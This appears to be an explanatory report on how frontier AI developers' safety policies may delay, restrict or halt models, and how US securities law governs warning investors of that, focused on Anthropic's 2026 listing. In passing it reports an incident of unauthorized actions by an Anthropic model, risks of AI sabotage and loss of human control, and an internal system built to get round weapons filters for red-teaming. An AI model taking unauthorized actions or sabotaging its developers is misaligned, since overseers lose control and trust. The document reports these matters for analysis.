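# Disclosing to investors that AI safety policies may delay, restrict or halt products

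## Safety policies, prospectuses and AI companies on the stock market

Developers of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, publish safety policies, which set out how they will test a new model for dangerous abilities and decide what to do if the tests find any. Under such a policy, a company may postpone training a model, decline to release it, or let only selected customers use it. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States also has to tell buyers what could harm their investment, including any promise to hold back its own products. In 2026, two developers of advanced AI came to the stock market and had to explain such a promise or the lack of one.

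Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the clearest case. People who buy its shares are paying largely for revenue from unreleased models. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80 percent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Yet on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company in this position has to decide what to tell investors about a promise to hold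 back a dangerous model when they are paying for the revenue it would bring.

### The policy and the prospectus

AI developers write their own safety policies and can revise them. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it updated in August 2026, and OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework. According to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, Anthropic's policy describes how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards as its models grow more powerful, in areas that include cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of human control. Outside researchers, officials, business customers and a developer's own staff read these policies to learn how the developer intends to act in situations that may not yet have arisen.

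The policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. For cyberattacks, the threshold might be the point where a model can break into well-defended networks without human help. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer needs the matching safeguards, such as filters against misuse or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it processes information, which a thief could copy). Reaching the threshold causes a delay only if those safeguards are not ready. Much of this is a matter of opinion. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

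Proposals to halt AI development based on test results predate the listings. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, described a process in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain research and development whenever a model fails. Other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too. Work resumes only after researchers have analyzed the capability, put precautions in place and reached certain safety thresholds. A single company's policy cannot require its rivals to pause, so a company that stops can lose its place in the market.

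A prospectus is the document a company uses to offer its shares to the public. In the United States it is the main part of the Form S-1 registration statement, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets. The company prepares it with lawyers and with the banks that will sell the shares, in this case Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among others. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes the usual S-1 as part box-checking exercise and part sales pitch.

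The SEC reviews the filing, but a notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the agency has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, nor ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offense. Professional fund managers read the document and so, at least in principle, do individual investors, many of whom have probably never read a safety policy. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for retail investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

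A prospectus includes risk factors, which are passages about things that could harm the investment. Most are mundane, such as the loss of key staff. Anthropic's risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages and included threats to humanity, while SpaceX's took up 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Length is weak evidence of candor, though. Jay Ritter, a scholar of initial public offerings (IPOs, companies' first sales of shares to the public), noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public.

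Withholding a dangerous model is therefore both an intended result of the safety policy and a possible loss that the prospectus needs to disclose to shareholders. Anthropic's legal form allows for some such losses. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.

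### Postponed training, withheld release, restricted release

Headlines often use the word "pause" for quite different decisions, which stop different things and cost different amounts.

A company postpones training when it delays or interrupts the computation that produces a model, as Anthropic decided to do in November. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage, from November to January, according to a paragraph by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning the fit between its behavior and human intentions, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic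 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Existing products stayed on sale, so the delay threatens later revenue more than current revenue. Outsiders cannot easily measure its cost. One reader of the post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the interval on later stages of work it had already planned.

Anthropic had paused training before, while it was still a private company. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in response to two incidents that came to light in late July, one of which involved unauthorized actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model. Amodei presented the November delay, by contrast, as a precaution.

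Withholding a release means postponing or cancelling the sale of a model that the company has already paid to train. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 over its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model had performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

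Anthropic may have withheld releases as well. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report on Amodei's November essay, reports that the company is pausing the general release of new advanced models, with "costly delays" to internal and customer launches. The Associated Press account carried by WPXI mentions only the delay in training. The six weeks apply to pretraining and are not the length of a pause in releases.

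In a restricted release, a company offers a model, or some of its abilities, only to selected users. It keeps some of the revenue and gives up the rest. Anthropic described such "trusted access programs" in its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Restrictions can also apply to a developer's own staff. Anthropic said in November that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models, Scripps News reported. Anthropic's prospectus also raised the possibility of withdrawing a model already on sale. The loss would be similar to that from withholding a release, except that customers may already depend on the product.

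In all of these cases, the developer still has bills to pay. AI developers sign long-term contracts for chips, servers and data-center capacity, known as compute commitments, and often have to pay for what they reserve even if they don't use it. NDTV Profit noted that Anthropic's revenue rises and falls with usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A late model can therefore leave the company paying for capacity that brings in less revenue than planned.

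### Who decides to stop

A company's own decision or government pressure can delay, restrict or halt a product. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review, in which developers may give federal agencies confidential access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to slow the launch of its GPT-5.6 model so that officials could study the cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told employees that the model would no longer launch with a full public release, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027*. OpenAI changed the launch because it agreed to a government request, not because its own safety policy or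 a binding order required it.

Amodei would like governments to have the power to give such orders. WPXI reported that in his November essay he called for slowing development by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match.

Investors have reason to care whether a company or a government decides to delay or halt a product. A rule that applied to every developer would also hold back a company's rivals, but they can carry on if the company stops by its own choice. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Yeni Şafak, acknowledged that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Shareholders can also try to talk managers out of a voluntary delay, but managers have much less discretion under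 a government order.

### The listings of 2026

Google and Meta were public companies long before they built advanced AI models. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share. Financial Express reported that it raised $75 billion, while The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* put the figure above $85 billion.

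Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) described reports in December 2025 that Anthropic had brought in a law firm to work on a possible listing. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1. A confidential submission lets the SEC's staff comment on a draft before the public sees it, but by 28 September Reuters had reviewed a copy of Anthropic's draft and reported on its contents.

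Anthropic filed the registration statement publicly on 26 October, with the price and number of shares left blank. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, which allowed the sale to go ahead, and Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each.

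Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The shares initially sold were worth $81.3 billion at the offer price, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing holders sold about $2 billion of that. By the time the offering closed on 20 November, the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) gave a final total of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price. The shares fell below the offer price early on, then reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

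OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, but its listing has reportedly been postponed to 2027. According to The Decoder, unnamed people involved in the discussions told the New York Times in June that Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation and that advisers feared volatile markets. By September the explanation had shifted towards safety. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Altman calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and discounts the markets as the cause. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) links the wait to safety fears. Both explanations may be true. The June one rests on anonymous sources, and the September one comes from Altman, who has an interest in giving the more creditable reason.

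### Two questions for investors and the public

The listings raise the question of how companies present safety commitments to investors as risks to revenue, including which delays they describe, how definitely they describe them, and what they say about the cost. Another question is whether public markets weaken the commitments.

Anthropic's position is that safety and sales support each other. It told investors that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI systems, Wang and Soni reported. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But Wang and Soni also cite analysts and experts who doubt that any leading developer would slow down if that might give rivals an advantage.

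Pressure from shareholders could lead managers to soften what they tell investors, the safety policy itself, or both. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi read the October filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concluded that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model, without a matching commitment from its rivals.

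## When the safety policies call for a delay, a restriction or a halt

A safety policy puts revenue at risk only when it requires a company to do something its managers would otherwise avoid. A lawyer reading one for an investor would look for what triggers action, what action must follow, who decides, and how the company can escape or rewrite the obligation. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and the policy now requires the company to stop in far fewer situations than it once did.

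### Anthropic's pledge of 2023

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that these commitments took an if-then form based on capability thresholds, and that each set of safeguards corresponded to an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and the more stringent ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models concerned.

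*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause development. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. An investor who knew a model's test results and the state of the safeguards could in principle have worked out whether Anthropic had to pause.

But the pledge was always conditional. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defense of the 2026 rewrite, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The author concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself.

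### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, kept the pledge but gave Anthropic more room to decide when it applied. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was still far enough from the capability thresholds. It also raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. A threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help became a "checkpoint", so reaching it would lead to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards.

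Anthropic made these changes because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and because the three-month schedule left staff rushing evaluations instead of improving them. It also admitted to a few lapses under the first version, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late, and judged that they had posed minimal risk. The lapses led only to this disclosure and some changes to the policy.

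The rule on deployment stayed much the same through all three versions of this period. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model in two situations: when the model was far enough below the thresholds, or when it had passed one but Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to promptly contain the risk with interim measures. A delay in the safeguards therefore did not always delay the product, because quicker interim measures might be enough.

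Anthropic also adjusted the safeguards themselves. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a foreign state. Later that month it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic argued that the dangers did not come mainly from employees stealing a model, and it did not suggest that it would have had to postpone a release without the change. Even so, investors may want to note that a company can satisfy such a policy by changing the required safeguards as well as by building them.

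### Version 3.0 and the reasons for it

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its whole safety policy.

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic planned to do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The demanding standards became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

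Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were ambiguous, especially in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results, and stronger models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

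These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

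The main objection is that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited Anthropic with admitting the change openly and in advance, but argued that it had broken promises on which others had based important decisions. He thought this would make it harder for developers to trust one another, or for governments to trust them, the next time they try to coordinate. This is awkward for Anthropic, which justified the change by citing a lack of coordination. In a second post, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concluded that the reader has to fall back on trusting the company.

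Anthropic would reply that a promise it could not have kept was worth little. It could have preserved the old form by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The old promise may well have been unrealistic at the highest levels, but the ASL-3 safeguards had proved manageable, and the company dropped the general duty to stop along with the parts it thought impossible.

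### What triggers action now

Anthropic's version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, lists four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons that already exist;
- replacing the rare human experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
- having enough access and independence inside important organizations that sabotage by the AI system could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely;
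- automating, or dramatically accelerating, the research of large teams of top scientists in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. For the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters that block dangerous requests. For sabotage, it promises to describe its models' abilities and its monitoring in public risk reports. This work could delay a release, but the policy does not explicitly require a delay.

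Only the research threshold can lead to an explicit duty to delay. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic's commitments on delay all depend on that term. For now the company applies the threshold only to AI research. A model could cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold also covers a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as progress at double both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

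Doubling here means two years of progress in one. Because gains in AI multiply, the jump is larger than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of using it each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring nine times nine, or an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic has had to clarify this definition repeatedly. In April 2026 it specified that progress itself had to double, not just its researchers' productivity. In July it added that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if the company believed progress would have been far slower without AI. Research could therefore rely very heavily on AI without meeting the definition.

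The acceleration is hard to measure as well as to define. In August Anthropic reported that AI was accelerating its progress by less than a factor of two. The research organization METR then reviewed the evidence, including unpublished figures from Anthropic. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the unpublished figures implied a factor of 1.97. An obligation worth billions of dollars could depend on the difference between that figure and 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

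On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on the models it already had. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. One day earlier, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner argues that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of research. He adds that Anthropic did not identify the future models or publish enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

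Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under the policy, the company plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and search the logs for threats, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and improve its own attempts to break its safeguards. It must also publish risk reports on this work, with outside review.

### The commitments that depend on competitors

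The duty to delay is in Appendix A of the policy, which describes three scenarios. They differ in what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", the company has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a "significant lead". The policy does not specify how many months such a lead must be or how to measure it.

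The scenario headed "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a convincing case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until, as far as it can judge, it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction. "General upleveling" applies if a single competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

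These commitments leave a large gap. If Anthropic and a less careful rival are both close to building a highly capable model, neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards. This could be the usual situation, since Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The duties also require "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. If it remains unsure, it has to use its judgment, and no fixed rule requires it to wait.

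Press reports simplified this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The condition for Anthropic's duty is stricter, since the duty can lapse before any competitor has released anything. But Anthropic did not promise to continue development. In April it clarified that it may pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate, and the July text commits it to "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that Appendix A does not cover.

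### Who decides, and who can change the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and make the final decision on any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in choosing the directors. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve.

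The trust has gained some powers since February. It can ask for an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The company must commission an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not properly judge the risk. Reviewers can criticize the company's reasoning in public, but the policy does not let them block a release. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

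The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The policy does not require the trust's consent to these changes or give shareholders a vote on them. Anthropic can publish a revision on the day it takes effect, so investors may not learn of a new restriction, or the end of an old one, until then.

More detailed plans are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company can change these too, although it promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of a goal working as intended. Anthropic had planned to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well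 as all the participants in its reward program for outside testers combined. It reported reaching this goal in October 2026.

Some of Anthropic's recent restraint is not yet in the policy. Amodei described the steps he announced on 30 November, including the delay in pretraining, as voluntary actions that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Anthropic was also considering a policy revision to keep humans in control of how it develops its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. A future version of the policy could therefore be stricter as well as looser.

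### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, within months of Anthropic's policy, and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. It sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented new routes. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-defended critical systems without human help.

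If a model reaches High, OpenAI can finish training it, but its sale may be delayed because OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. This duty to halt is firmer than any duty in Anthropic's version 3.4 because it does not depend on OpenAI being ahead of its rivals.

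Whether a model has reached a level, and whether the safeguards are good enough, are still matters of judgment. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

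The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

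The two companies' clauses treat uncertainty about competitors differently. OpenAI's requirements stay in place until it can show what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once it has evidence about its rivals. An investor in OpenAI would therefore face a greater risk of a compulsory halt, at least under the 2025 text, which OpenAI can revise just as Anthropic revises its own.

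### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels. A model that reaches one of these levels can go on general release only after the appropriate governance body within the company has accepted a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A missing or weak safety case would delay the release. But Google DeepMind states that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

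Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has the bluntest wording. If a model would significantly help bring about a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of a biological weapon, Meta classes the risk as high and does not release the model. If the model would uniquely enable such an outcome, Meta classes the risk as critical and stops development until it can reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" has some of the effect of a competitor clause, because a model may not count as critical if attackers could achieve the same result with other existing tools.

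xAI relies more on numerical tests. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has a standard for deployment under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects. It should also lie in less than half of the cases in a test of honesty. A model that fails could presumably pass after further training or with better filters, so the likely effect is a short delay. The framework also provides for a temporary shutdown if keeping a system running would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. xAI chooses these tests and limits, and can change them.

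### A duty to stop and a discretion to stop

Suppose a company finds in March that its new model has reached a capability threshold, but the matching safeguards need another three months. Under a fixed duty, such as Anthropic's original pledge, the company must delay the release until June unless it finds an adequate interim measure or rewrites the policy. Investors can estimate the risk of such a delay if they know the threshold, the test results and the progress of the safeguards. Managers who would rather sell the model in March have to break a public promise or openly change it.

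If a safety policy lets a company decide whether to stop, the company might release the model in March, restrict it to selected users, or wait until June or longer. The result depends on how managers weigh the danger against the competition, and investors see little of the evidence. The company can also stop when its policy does not require it to, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

A fixed duty makes lost sales more likely, but it should reduce the chance that the company releases something disastrous and then faces lawsuits, regulators and departing customers. Discretion lets managers avoid a delay that would achieve little, for instance when a rival is already selling an equally dangerous model, but it also lets them release a model they should have held back. Investors in a company with wide discretion therefore rely mainly on its managers' judgment, while under a fixed duty they depend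 more on the quality of the tests and on whether the duty will survive the next revision of the policy.

Most of the current policies mix the two. The table sets out the main terms, with Anthropic's older policy for comparison.

| Policy | Trigger | Consequence | Decision-maker | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 1.0 to 2.2 (2023–2025) | Model passes a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards; interim measures possible in the later versions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer in the later versions | Company may revise its commitments if rivals do not make similar ones |
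| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Highly capable model, plus evidence of a significant lead or of strong safeguards at all relevant competitors | Delay to development and deployment as needed; otherwise a discretion to pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if rivals' risks are a major reason to proceed | Duty ends with the significant lead, and does not arise without the required evidence |
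| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | High: no deployment without sufficient safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has defined them | Chief executive or appointee, advised by an internal group; board can reverse | Requirements may fall if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability level | No general release until the company accepts a safety case | Internal governance body | Adoption may depend on what other organizations do |
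| Meta, February 2025 | High or critical risk of a catastrophic outcome | High: no release. Critical: development stops | Senior managers | Critical level applies only if the model "uniquely" enables the outcome |
| xAI, August 2025 | Failed safety tests, or a serious danger from a running system | Further work before deployment, or a temporary shutdown | xAI's own staff | Company sets the tests and limits |

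## When securities law requires the warning, and how it must be worded

A delayed model can cost shareholders money whether a safety policy required the delay or managers chose it. US securities law has no special rule for safety policies, so a lawyer drafting an AI developer's prospectus works from general rules, most of them in Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. Court decisions determine when a statement is misleading, which it can be even if every word is true.

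### Risk factors and known trends

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, on risk factors, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky, according to the text reprinted by the National Law Review. The company must explain concisely how each risk affects the business, and FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* adds that the explanation must be in plain English. The SEC last amended the item in 2020, when it replaced "most significant" risks with "material" ones and told companies to put generic risks at the end.

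A sentence such as "our commitment to safety may affect our results" would barely meet this standard. A useful risk factor would name the decisions the company might make, such as postponing training or restricting a release, and explain that sales could fall while the company kept paying for its compute commitments.

Item 303 covers management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), the part of a filing in which managers explain the company's results and finances. Deloitte's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations (MD&A)* says they must disclose known trends, events and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. A late model could fall under this requirement, which Pillsbury's *Amendments to Reg S K Items Annexes* specifies includes known events reasonably likely to change the relationship between costs and revenues.

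The two items apply at different stages. If a developer files a prospectus before testing its next model, the chance that the model will prove too dangerous to release belongs in the risk factors. If tests then show that the model has crossed a capability threshold and the safeguards need another three months, managers know of a specific uncertainty and probably have to discuss it in the MD&A as well. The SEC treats "reasonably likely" as more than remote but less than probable, so managers cannot wait until a delay is certain.

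The SEC had changed neither item by late November 2026, but it was reviewing both. In January its chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K and complained that it produced too much immaterial information (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In a February speech, he said regulators had expected two or three pages of risk factors when they extended the requirement to annual reports in 2005, but lawyers had since lengthened them to protect companies from lawsuits (Mondaq, *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*).

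Atkins suggested moving common risks into a shared list outside company filings. Alternatively, the SEC could shield companies from liability for not discussing well-publicized events that affect most businesses. Neither idea would obviously cover a voluntary pause in training, because the pause arises from one company's own policy. As of 23 November, the SEC had not proposed any meaningful reform of securities litigation, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). The SEC's most recent proposal on Regulation S-K, ten days earlier, concerned executive pay.

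### Materiality

Both items depend on whether a fact is material. The Supreme Court set the general test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which a shareholder complained that a takeover document left out facts about the buyer's influence over the company. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, so it is not enough that a shareholder might have wanted to know it.

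Under this test, describing a company's published safety policy in a prospectus probably adds little if investors have already read about it, but disclosing an unpublished evaluation result showing that the company's next model has crossed a threshold could add much more.

A possible pause is harder to judge because it may never happen. The Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), in which a manufacturer had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, though it was. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on a balance between its probability and its magnitude for the company as a whole. An unlikely event can therefore be material if its effects would be large enough.

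Consider an invented developer that expects $60 billion in revenue next year, a third of it from a model it has not yet released. The model would bring in $20 billion over the year, or $5 billion every three months if sales were steady. Managers see a 10 percent chance that safety problems will delay it by three months. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives

0.10 × $5 billion = $0.5 billion,

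or about 0.8 percent of annual revenue. The table shows how the figure changes as the company learns more.

| Invented situation | Chance of a three-month delay | Revenue lost if it happens | Probability-weighted loss | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing has not begun | 10% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.8% |
| Model crosses a threshold and safeguards are unfinished | 60% | $5 billion | $3 billion | 5% |
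| Managers decide to delay | 100% | $5 billion | $5 billion | 8.3% |

The Court did not tell companies to multiply the two numbers, and it set no cut-off. SEC staff guidance from 1999 accepts 5 percent as a starting point for judging errors in financial statements but rejects it as a complete test. Investors would probably want to know about the risk, because the delay would cost more than 8 percent of the year's revenue if it happened, but a lawyer who saw only the 0.8 percent might leave it out. If the same company expected a profit of $6 billion and could not cut its costs, losing $5 billion of sales would eliminate most of that profit.

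The example also doesn't account for customers who use older models instead, which would reduce the loss, or who switch permanently to a rival, which would increase it. Managers know more about both possibilities than investors do.

The answer can differ for the MD&A. In 1989 the SEC told companies that Item 303 requires managers to decide whether a known uncertainty is reasonably likely to come about, rather than apply the balancing test from *Basic*. If they cannot tell, they must assume that it will, and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. The managers in the example might reasonably describe the delay as a risk factor and leave it out of the MD&A if its likelihood were 10 percent, but that would be hard to justify at 60 percent.

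### When "may" is misleading

Lawyers like the word "may" in risk factors because it doesn't commit the company to a prediction. But using it after the event has happened is dangerous, because readers may think it hasn't.

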